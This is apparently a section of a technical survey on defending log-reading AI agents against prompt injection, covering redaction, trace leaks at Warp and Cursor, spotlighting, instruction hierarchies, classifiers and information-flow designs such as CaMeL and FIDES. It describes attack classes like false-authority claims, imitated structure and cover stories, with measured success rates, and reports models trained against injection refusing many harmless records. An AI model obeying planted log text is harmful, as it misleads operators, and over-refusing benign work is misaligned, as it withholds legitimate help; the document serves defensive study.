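The operator can keep only the category of the attack or a hash of the request, but an investigator could then count similar requests without being able to find out which weakness they were probing. Or the operator can record the text and use read controls, such as field masking or a separate store, to keep it from the model. Write controls can limit which programs create records and how much they copy, but they can't stop a request's author from writing to the log if the operator keeps the request's text.

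IANS therefore advises security teams to treat these systems as open to anyone and to limit what an agent may do with whatever it reads. Tenet's recommendations also focus on the agent and include blocking its outbound network access by default and requiring a person to approve its commands.

### Read access and private data

Secrets end up in logs by accident. People sometimes type their password into the username box, and a server that logs failed usernames then stores the password. Programs print access keys in error messages, and web addresses can contain email addresses or the codes that reset an account.

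Before operators connected agents to their logs, a secret of this kind mostly stayed in the log unless somebody searched for it. An agent searches all day and reports what it finds to other people. Suppose a volunteer asks the garden club's agent why she can't log in. The agent searches the login records, finds a failed attempt in which the treasurer typed a password as a username, and quotes it as an example of a common mistake, giving the volunteer the treasurer's password without any attacker being involved.

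One remedy is to run each query with the permissions of the person who asked. The volunteer's question would then return only records that she could open herself. This requires the log store to support permissions for individual records or fields, which takes work to set up and slows down searches. The remedy also doesn't cover an agent that is started by an alert, since there is no person whose permissions it could use. The operator has to give that agent its own permissions, and should base them on who will read its findings. If the agent posts them in a channel for all staff, it shouldn't read records that only the security team may see.

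Agents also put material in places more public than anyone intended. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) describes more than 13,000 images, some showing customer records, that coding agents had placed in public code repositories. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting both where an agent may write and what it may read.

The credential an agent uses to read the log is a secret too. If it expires after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, but the operator then needs a service that issues new credentials and keeps working during an outage, when the agent needs the logs most. A short lifetime doesn't help much against an intruder who can copy everything in a few minutes, or who controls the machine that receives the new credentials. Limiting each credential to a few records and to known network addresses makes a stolen one less useful.

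### Redaction before the model call

Redaction means removing or replacing private data in a record before somebody else reads it. It protects the people the data belongs to, whereas field masking, as in AIOpsShield, protects the agent by hiding text that strangers wrote. The two often apply to different fields.

Typically, software between the log store and the model searches each record for patterns such as the known formats of access keys, payment card numbers and email addresses. It replaces each match with a consistent label, as AIOpsShield does. Neither the model nor the company that runs it receives the original value, so the model can't repeat it in an answer, even if an attacker plants text instructing it to.

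The software will miss some secrets. An access key has a recognisable format, but a password can be any string of characters, and a sentence in a support ticket may identify someone without naming them. A filter that catches 99.9% of credentials would still leave ten in a store that contains 10,000, and an intruder may need only one. A stricter filter catches more but also removes harmless identifiers that the agent needs, such as the number linking a request to the error it caused.

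Redacting just before the model call leaves secrets in the store, where an intruder or another program can still read them. Redacting when the program first writes the record hides them from every later reader, but nobody can recover the original value if an investigation needs it. Programs should never log credentials, since an investigator rarely needs a working password. If a credential gets into a log anyway, its owner should replace it rather than rely on deleting the record, especially if the store is write-once.

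### Protecting the agent's own traces

An agent's run produces another log, called a trace, which may include the agent's instructions, the text it read, its tool calls and their results. Operators need traces to find out why an agent did something. But a trace can also contain copies of secrets from every system the agent accessed, including systems with much stricter access rules than the trace store. Redacting text before the model call keeps some of these secrets out of the trace, but not those that arrive through a tool whose output isn't filtered.

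Warp makes a development environment for directing coding agents. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026), citing BleepingComputer, reports that in October 2026 attackers exploited a vendor in Warp's infrastructure and exposed agents' decision logs and user telemetry. Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, said that the company detected the operation within hours and that "roughly 1% of Warp users may have been impacted". Antipov (2026), in *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой*, estimates that 1% would be about 8,000 people, based on Warp's figure of at least 800,000 users.

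Warp did not say whether the exposed data included source code, prompts or credentials. Antipov also notes that, according to Warp's documentation, users can turn off analytics, but the service must still store records of cloud conversations and agent runs for those features to work. Warp's systems could therefore still have held agent traces from a user who had turned off analytics.

Cursor, another maker of coding agents, reported a theft of traces in *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November. It had shared the traces with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for others. An attacker obtained the access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the traces, most of which dated from 2025. A small number of them contained unredacted credentials, affecting less than 0.01% of customers.

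The attacker used those few credentials to get into other services that Cursor relied on, found more credentials there, and eventually placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension where Cursor users would download it. The copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor has since replaced the exposed credentials, begun scanning more of its internal data for secrets, and limited the networks from which its service providers' credentials can be used.

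The Fireworks breach exposed different data at other customers. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that attackers accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a maker of office software. At Uber, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. A monitoring system that looks for failed logins or unknown users will miss this kind of theft. David recommends sending vendors as little data as possible, limiting what each key can access and where it can be used, and practising how to cut off a vendor's access quickly.

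Deleting old traces would also have helped Cursor, since the attacker couldn't then have copied records from 2025. But an operator who discovers months later that an agent made a harmful change will need the trace to find out which record misled it. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after a few weeks and keep a list of the sources the agent read, the tools it called and the changes it made. The operator could then link the harmful change to a particular log entry, as long as the log store still had it.

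## Marking and screening untrusted text before the model reads it

An operator who lets a model read a log containing strangers' text can still mark that text so the model can tell it apart from instructions, or screen it and withhold whatever looks like an attack.

A mark works only if the model treats the marked text as data. Suppose the garden club's software puts the browser name between tags and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. The model still reads the name, and nothing prevents it from following an instruction there. A rule that software enforces doesn't depend on the model. If the software deletes the browser name before the model call, the model can't follow an instruction in it. Many products combine marks and rules, and a buyer needs to know which protections depend on the model.

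### Tags, delimiters and Spotlighting

The simplest mark is a tag that names the field. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three stronger marks. Each one changes the untrusted text and adds a warning to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

| Mark | What the model receives |
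|---|---|
| None | `browser=Firefox 140 on Linux` |
| Field tag | `<field name="browser">Firefox 140 on Linux</field>` |
| Delimiting | `<<Firefox 140 on Linux>>` |
| Datamarking | `Firefox^140^on^Linux` |
| Encoding | `RmlyZWZveCAxNDAgb24gTGludXg=` |

Delimiting puts markers only at the start and end of the text, while datamarking replaces every space with a symbol. Encoding converts the text to a scheme such as base64, which capable models can read.

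Hines and colleagues tested the marks on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning alone made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the attack's success rate by about half. When the task was to summarise, datamarking cut the rate from around 50% to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 could still do them.

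The researchers advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who learns the system prompt can insert the same symbols. Field tags have the same weakness. For datamarking, the researchers suggest choosing a character that ordinary text never contains and using software to remove any copies of it before adding the marks. A developer who uses field tags also needs a software rule that removes copies of the tags from the untrusted text.

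Datamarking suits prose better than logs. The path `/plants/tulips` contains no spaces, so it would reach the model unmarked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version Google used that avoids this problem by inserting a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Google found that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, which made the model less likely to interpret them as instructions. This suggests that the model made little use of the marks to tell where the text came from. Marking may therefore do less against a false explanation of a fault, which may contain no trigger phrase to break up.

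### Training a model to rank instructions by source

A developer can also train the model to make the distinction itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's system message the highest priority, the user's message the next highest, and tool results the lowest.

Their training data taught the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it was compatible with a higher one, as when a user asks a car-sales assistant to answer in Spanish. If the two conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it hadn't seen the lower one. The team counted every instruction in web search results as a conflict. They had another model plant instructions in search results and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those instructions weren't there. The trained model resisted several kinds of attack much better, including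 some that the training hadn't covered, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests. Later work has added ranks, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five.

This training helps only if the surrounding software gives each piece of text the right rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that a model trained this way gives text more influence once the software has labeled it as privileged. It is easy to give logs too high a rank. In the simplest assistant that Pandey and Bhujang built, the software pasted the records into the user's message, so a stranger's browser name had the same rank as the analyst's question. The same thing happens when an analyst pastes a log into a chat window, though normally not when an agent fetches the records with a tool.

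Training a model to ignore instructions inside data can also make it refuse harmless text too often for operations work. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two research methods for this training, StruQ and SecAlign. The StruQ model refused 70% to 71% of harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override". Of these samples, the SecAlign model refused at most 6.7% of the everyday ones, but 45% to 65% of those that also contained security terms. Runbooks and security logs are full of such terms, so an operator should test a model on harmless records before relying on its low attack success rate.

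### Removing keywords

A keyword filter searches for phrases that are common in attacks and deletes or replaces them before the model reads the text. It is fast and takes little compute, but it catches only the phrases on its list.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, compared such a filter with a screen that uses a language model. They planted 20 attacks in security alerts. The filter, built into the SIEM, caught three. The screen, which asked a model whether each alert contained an attempt to give it orders, caught 18. All 20 alerts contained attacks, so the test didn't measure how many harmless alerts either method would block. Model-based screening is also slower. In a similar set-up described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a request that passed every check needed three model calls instead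 of one.

### Four kinds of attack on a log assistant

Pandey and Bhujang tested tags, a keyword filter and restricted answers on the same records. Their assistant used gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each condition they generated 200 synthetic records, of which 120 described hostile activity such as password attacks and scanning. They added planted text to one field of each hostile record and left the other 80 alone. The planted text belonged to one of four classes:

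- Direct overrides order the model to disregard its instructions.
- False claims of authority present the text as a message from an administrator or a security lead.
- Imitated structure copies the layout of the prompt or of an earlier verdict, so that the record seems to have ended or an analyst seems to have decided already.
- Disguised text imitates encoded or machine-generated content.

The baseline had no defence beyond a description of the assistant's role. The second set-up put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third used the tags and a keyword filter. The fourth used the tags without the filter, and software forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

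An attack on classification succeeded if the model labelled a hostile record benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged staff from escalating. Successful attacks on summaries included those that made the model leave out the hostile activity, accept the planted instruction or end with an unjustified benign verdict.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and restricted answer |
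|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
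| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| All three tasks | Disguised text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all conditions | | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

With no defence, attacks on summaries succeeded 38% of the time on average, compared with 21% for each of the other tasks. Attacks that imitated structure corrupted 96% of summaries but rarely made the model call a record benign. The summaries usually omitted the hostile activity or played it down, so an operator who monitored the assistant by searching for benign verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

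The fall in the average from 26.6% to 11.8% makes the defences look better than they were, because it includes disguised-text attacks, which never worked, and direct overrides, which seldom did. For the other two classes of attack, the average fell from about 50% to 24% with restricted answers and to 23% with the keyword filter. Restricted answers therefore did better overall only because they stopped direct overrides.

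The filter seems to have made direct overrides more successful in summaries, where their success rate rose from 5% with tags to 15%. This may be because deleting a well-known attack phrase removes the clearest sign that the rest of the sentence is hostile.

### Why restricting the answer helped a false claim of authority

Restricting the answer did worse than tags alone against false claims of authority in classification, where the attack success rate rose from 15% to 33%. The rate also rose in recommendations, from 11% to 20%, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. In summaries, it fell from 44% to 24%.

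Pandey and Bhujang's explanation is that restricting the model's answer to a few labels comes too late. A keyword filter can damage a false claim before the model reads it, but restricting the answer leaves the claim intact, so the model has already given weight to the supposed administrator when it chooses a label. With few labels available, that influence leads it to label more records "benign". If a partly influenced model could write freely, it might report that a record looks like an attack but that an administrator has approved it, which would at least alert the analyst in a way that a single label can't.

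This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The three labels also included "suspicious", which should have left the model some room for doubt. The restriction may have helped with summaries because a freely written summary can omit or soften the evidence in many ways, which helps the attacker.

Software enforced the restriction, but the restriction governed only the form of the answer. The model still selected from the permitted answers.

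All these results come from one small and now old model reading synthetic records. They may not carry over to current models, and Pandey and Bhujang's comparison shows how quickly such findings go out of date. Their simulated assistant, based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but none succeeded against the real model. The success rates also cover only hostile records, so they don't show whether a defence led the model to misjudge harmless ones.

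### Newer models and cover stories

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found the same contrast between commands and plausible claims. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 reviewed security alerts from a simulated company, under a prompt that told them to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed instructions planted in the records caused Flash-Lite to close one case wrongly but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any wrongly.

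Canale then had another model write cover stories in the fields an attacker controls, for example describing the activity as authorised maintenance. The attacking model was given each verdict and could try again. It got Flash-Lite to close 56% of the cases within eight attempts, and Gemini 4 to close 17% (about 4 out of 24) within four. These figures exclude the cases that the models had wrongly closed without any planted text (19 of 46 for Flash-Lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4). A cover story is data, so a model can follow the prompt exactly and still treat the story as true.

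Canale's main protection limited which alerts the model could close. Software gave each alert a risk score based on all the signals about the people and machines involved. The model could close an alert only if this risk score was below 0.9 and the model output a confidence score of at least 0.9. With this rule, the cover stories succeeded in 30% of Flash-Lite's cases and 8% of Gemini 4's.

In a complete pipeline, the detection software found 127 attacks across three simulations. Of these, 102 reached human analysts regardless of the model's decisions, because the software sent at least one alert about each attack straight to them. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's decisions. It lost none of them, though it lost 4 of 23 in three later simulations. The confidence requirement is the weaker half of the rule because it relies on the confidence the model reports. Small models that Canale trained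 for the job reported 0.9 every time. The rule also can't help with attacks that the earlier software misses, and that software found only 17% of attacks of types it hadn't been tuned for.

### LogInject: several defences together

Karanjai and colleagues measured how well combined defences work. They tested three commercial models on LogInject-1.0, their set of 12,847 log records, 2,569 of which contain attacks. The attacks tried to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information and take over the model's output. With no added defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%.

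The researchers then combined input filtering, a prompt with stronger warnings, and checks on the model's output. The combination cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. If that rate applied to the whole test set, about 216 of the 2,569 attacks would get through. These figures don't measure how many harmless records the defences changed or blocked, so they don't show that the combination would be practical on a busy system.

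One of the attacks spread its text over several records. A filter that checks each record separately finds only fragments, but the model reads them together. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. An operator can also screen the assembled batch just before the model call.

### Screening with a classifier

A prompt injection classifier is usually a small model that reads a piece of text and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Software withholds the text if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Although software blocks the text, the decision still depends on a model's estimate, which can be wrong.

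*LogJack*'s test of commercial guardrails showed that log formatting can make attacks much harder for a classifier to detect. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that the form of the text also affects whether classifiers flag harmless records. Liu ran fifteen classifiers on tool results from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose tools return structured records somewhat like log entries. Individual classifiers flagged from none to over 90% of the harmless results. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a harmless message that a password had been updated. A classifier from ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench results.

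Detection varied just as much. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A classifier from Horizon-Labs did best on the agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu attributes these differences to how closely the form of the text resembles a classifier's training data. PIGuard's training data included full BIPIA inputs, and Horizon-Labs trained its classifier on text in the style of agents' tool results.

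Detection also depends on the kind of attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 61% to 69% of the AgentDojo attacks, depending on the version, with almost no false alarms. But it caught none of the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry. Operators therefore need to test a classifier on records from their own systems, with both commands and false explanations planted in them.

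Harmless security text often resembles an attack, which creates a further problem for security teams. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts from public sources.

In adaptive tests, attackers revise their text after seeing how a defence responds. These tests have shown that fixed tests overstate the protection from marks, classifiers and training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% in fixed tests to 41.8% in adaptive tests on one model.

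### A million records a day

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a very low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless records than attacks. Suppose a hosting company screens a million log records a day, and 100 of them contain planted text. If its classifier catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless records, it will flag about 90 attacks and 1,000 harmless records each day.

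| | Records | Share flagged | Withheld each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted text | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

The screen withholds about 1,090 records a day, and only 90 of them, or 8%, contain an attack. In general, if a share π of records contain attacks, the share of flagged records that really contain one is

π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With ten attacks a day instead of 100, this falls to just under 1%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins, concluding that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. Shire and Kim calculate the same effect for prompt injection. When attacks make up one input in ten, 89.3% of a classifier's flags are correct, but at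 one in a thousand only 7.0% are.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to demonstrate. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless records with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Liu's AgentDojo set contained 339 harmless results, so a classifier that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms a day at the hosting company.

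The company can withhold fewer harmless events by screening only what the model is about to read. In one of Canale's simulations, 845,018 events over two days led to 153 alerts for the model, each with at most 25 events attached. The model would therefore read no more than 3,825 events, of which a screen with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would withhold about four harmless ones.

Those four could still be important, because a classifier is most likely to make mistakes on security-related text. Also, if the software withholds every record that contains planted text, an attacker can hide a hostile request from the model by adding some obvious planted text to it.

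It is safer to mask only the flagged field, as AIOpsShield does with usernames, and leave the stored record unchanged. A false alarm on the tulip record would then hide only one browser name, which the model rarely needs.

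## Tracking untrusted data through an agent's steps

In Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, an agent read a blocked request in a firewall log and then changed a company's domain settings. A screen could have prevented this only by recognising the planted text. Software that tracked what the agent had read could have prevented it without examining the text, by refusing to let the agent change domain settings after it had read a stranger's words.

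In information-flow control, software attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels along as programs and models process the data, and checks them before any action. The most important labels here are integrity labels, which record how far the operator trusts the sources that influenced a piece of data. The drawback is that the software will refuse even a correct repair if it depends on what the agent read in an untrusted log. Most of the designs below try to recover some of this lost usefulness.

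### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning worked out the general theory in 1976. In her model, every piece of data belongs to a class, and a rule specifies which classes information may flow between. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class at or above both. A result computed from data in two classes belongs to that lowest class.

Early work on such classes mostly concerned secrecy. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model applied them to integrity. Under Biba's strict policy, a program can't read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. A looser version, the low-water-mark policy, lets the program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least trusted data it has read. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* says low-level information "pollutes" whoever reads it. The looser policy suits agents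 because they often have to read untrusted text to be useful.

With just two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, the ordering is T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The symbol ⊔, called the join, picks the less trusted of two labels. If a step reads the inputs x₁ to xₙ and produces y, then

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

where ℓ means "the label of". The output is trusted only if every input was.

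Suppose the garden club asks its agent to email the web server's owner a summary of last night's errors. The agent reads the asset list, which names the club's machines and their owners and which only administrators can edit. It then reads the log, which contains browser names that strangers wrote. The asset list has the label T and the log has the label U, so anything the model writes after reading both has the label

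T ⊔ U = U

This includes the owner's address, even if the model copied it correctly from the asset list. If the club's rules require a trusted address, the software has to block the email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes more detailed labels. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written a piece of data, and combining two integrity labels gives the union of their lists. A secrecy label lists everyone who may read the data, and combining two of those gives the intersection. For example, if the administrators and the security volunteer may read the log, and the administrators and the treasurer may read the asset list, only the administrators may read a summary of both.

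### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee that labels can support is noninterference, which means that untrusted input cannot change trusted decisions. If the agent runs twice with the same request and asset list but different logs, every output labelled T should be the same in both runs. Since a language model's choice of words is partly random, the guarantee for an agent is that each trusted output has the same probability in both runs.

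Untrusted data can affect a decision without being copied into it. If a program isolates the web server whenever the log mentions a break-in, a stranger can trigger the isolation by getting a suitable entry recorded, even though the command contains no words from the log. The usual remedy is to label the branch, so that everything the program does because of an untrusted condition is also treated as untrusted. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, applies both this rule and the combining rule. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and so is any step that runs only because of what the email contained.

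### How one record makes everything untrusted

In ordinary code, an analyst can see which inputs each line uses. A language model mixes everything in its context, so its output might depend on any of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes separating these influences inside a model as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, the safe default is to give the model's output the same label as the least trusted data the model read.

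The context also persists from step to step. Once it contains a log record, the agent's next query is untrusted, and so are all later conclusions and any actions based on them. Researchers call this spread "label creep". In an ordinary program, an untrusted branch eventually ends and later steps can be trusted again. *Trident* (2026) presents a design for agents that have to change their plans as they read. It points out that such an agent decides again after every observation, so the branch never ends.

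Costa and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark to measure how label checks affect task completion. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four settings in runs without attacks, and 152 attacks succeeded in the other runs. With label checks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 42% of its tasks. In the banking setting, completion fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

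Dividing the work among several agents helps, because an agent that never receives text from the log keeps its trusted label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 5 to 20 agents working on tasks of 20 tool calls. Labels spread less with more agents and direct links between them, but the number of links to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. Even an ideal arrangement of links didn't prevent the spread, and they conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels deliberately. The simulations included no language models, and they measured how many tool calls a restrictive label reached, not how many tasks failed.

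### A planner that never reads the log

Another way to keep the agent's decisions trusted is to stop the model that makes them from reading the log at all. The developer Simon Willison proposed such a design, the dual-LLM pattern, which uses two models. The planner chooses the tools but never reads untrusted text, and the reader reads that text but has no tools. The club's task would go like this:

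1. The planner receives the request and the tool descriptions. It asks for the owner's address from the asset list and for last night's log.
2. The software fetches both. It shows the planner the address but stores the log under the name LOG, and tells the planner only that LOG exists.
3. The planner asks for a summary of LOG. The reader writes one, and the software stores it as SUMMARY with the label U.
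4. The planner asks to send SUMMARY to the owner's address. The software inserts the text without showing it to the planner.

Text planted in the log can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the address, add a recipient or call a tool. The owner might still receive an email stating that nothing happened, so this design protects much better against harmful actions than against wrong conclusions.

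### CaMeL: writing the plan in advance

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds label tracking to this pattern. Its planner writes a complete program before the agent reads any data. For the club's task, the program might be:

```
owner   = asset_list.owner("web-1")             # trusted
log     = read_log("web-1", "last night")       # untrusted
summary = reader("Summarise the errors", log)   # untrusted
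send_email(to=owner, text=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks the label of each variable. Before sending the email, it checks a policy, which might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text.

Such tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program takes a branch that changes the variable. But an unchanged variable also reveals which branch the program took, so a secret can leak through a value still labeled public. They also found that when a program fails, CaMeL retries it from ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels. Whether a program fails can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause enough retries could extract the secret one bit at a time.

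CaMeL's policies are effective against attacks, but they reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of attack-free runs with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with the policies on. In *Trident*'s tests on the whole benchmark with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 42.3% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for an unprotected agent.

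### FIDES: hiding only the untrusted values

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It also hides less. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides only the parts that would make the planner's context less trusted. If the club has already labelled each field, using templates like AIOpsShield's for instance, the tulip record would reach the planner like this:

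```
time: 09:14:22   status: 404   path: #log_0.path   browser: #log_0.browser
```

The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool by name. It can also read the value, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the software will block any action that requires a trusted decision. Alternatively, it can have an isolated model answer a question about the value in a fixed form, such as yes or no. If the club wants an alert whenever the log shows an attack, the planner can have the isolated model check for one, read only the answer and send the alert if the answer is yes. The answer still comes from an untrusted source, but a policy can allow its use because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

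With label checks on, FIDES using GPT-4o completed 50% of AgentDojo tasks, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with the same checks, and no attack succeeded. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead grew to 16 points. These tests didn't use fixed-form answers, so they don't measure what the third option would add.

FIDES does not provide full noninterference. For secrets, its guarantee covers data that the agent copies from place to place, but not what an observer could learn from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues consider the full guarantee too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

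### The LLMbda calculus: guarantees checked by machine

Garby and colleagues responded to CaMeL's leaks by designing LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. The conversation with the model also has a label, the join of the labels of everything sent to it. A program can fork the conversation into a temporary copy and clear that copy before asking the model about the log in it. The software discards the copy after the model answers, and the main conversation remains trusted. Developers can therefore write the separation between planner and reader into an ordinary program and change it from task to task.

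A proof in the proof-checking language Lean shows that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference, as long as the program doesn't deliberately relabel untrusted data. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and it applies to the interpreter that calls the model, not just to a simplified description of that interpreter. Untrusted data can still affect whether a program finishes. The guarantee is also only useful if the operator labels sources correctly and puts checks on sensitive tools.

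Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, first tests its plan in a simulated world, where error messages can't contain text from outsiders, and then runs it for real. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the attack-free banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Because there were only 16 tasks, Randori's completion rate could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both on a task that told the agent to make a payment as instructed in a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

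The table shows the share of attack-free tasks that several designs completed in AgentDojo with and without label checks.

| Design | Tasks and model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | All four settings, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | All four settings, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 37.5% |
| Randori | Banking, GPT-5.2 | Always on | 75% |
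| Type-checked agent | Slack messaging | 71% | 38% |

In the last design, from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent has to write its actions as code in a strictly typed language. Before any of the code runs, a type checker rejects it if it could break the policy. Garby and colleagues report the figures in the table, which correspond to 15 and 8 of 21 tasks.

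AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show how much these designs protect a strong model. In *Trident*'s tests, an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of them. Label checks are still useful because they don't rely on the model's resistance, but with a strong model they cause tasks to fail every day and may rarely stop an attack.

### Endorsement and finer labels

Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL comes from endorsement, a deliberate, rule-governed decision to treat untrusted data as more trusted for a stated purpose. When Garby and colleagues removed Randori's ability to endorse data, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. But endorsement also made the two successful attacks possible, since the agent had to treat the file's payment instructions as trusted. LLMbda doesn't stop a planner from endorsing too much,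 and the theorem guarantees only that endorsing untrusted data won't cause secrets to leak.

Operators therefore need rules for what an agent may endorse. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example from software builds. A build log may include the name of the file that failed, and an agent needs that name to repair the build. But the log's contents should not determine which tool the agent uses, mark a change as approved or trigger another attempt.

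In Santos-Grueiro's system, trusted code checks that the name is a valid path in the project and then releases it for use in a single field of a single tool. The agent can also quote a line of the log in a comment, but the line stays untrusted if another agent later reads it. Before any action, the software checks three things:

- Every protected field, such as the file path, has a trusted source or a release for that field.
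- Someone with authority has approved the exact effect, such as the particular change to a file.
- The agent has permission to act now. Each permission works once, so text in a log can't make the agent repeat an action that is harmless the first time.

The system tracks what untrusted data influences as well as where it is copied. If a log entry leads the model to restart a server, the system treats that decision as untrusted, even though the word "restart" came from the operator's list of tools. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no unauthorised field, effect or action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks (58%).

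### Estimating which inputs mattered

The default rule marks an output as untrusted even if the model ignored the untrusted input. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate which inputs the model really used to produce the output. Their tool examines the model's attention, which is how the model draws on earlier parts of its context, and learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. When they tuned it to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. In an agent with label checks, it removed about half of the label creep and let no attack through.

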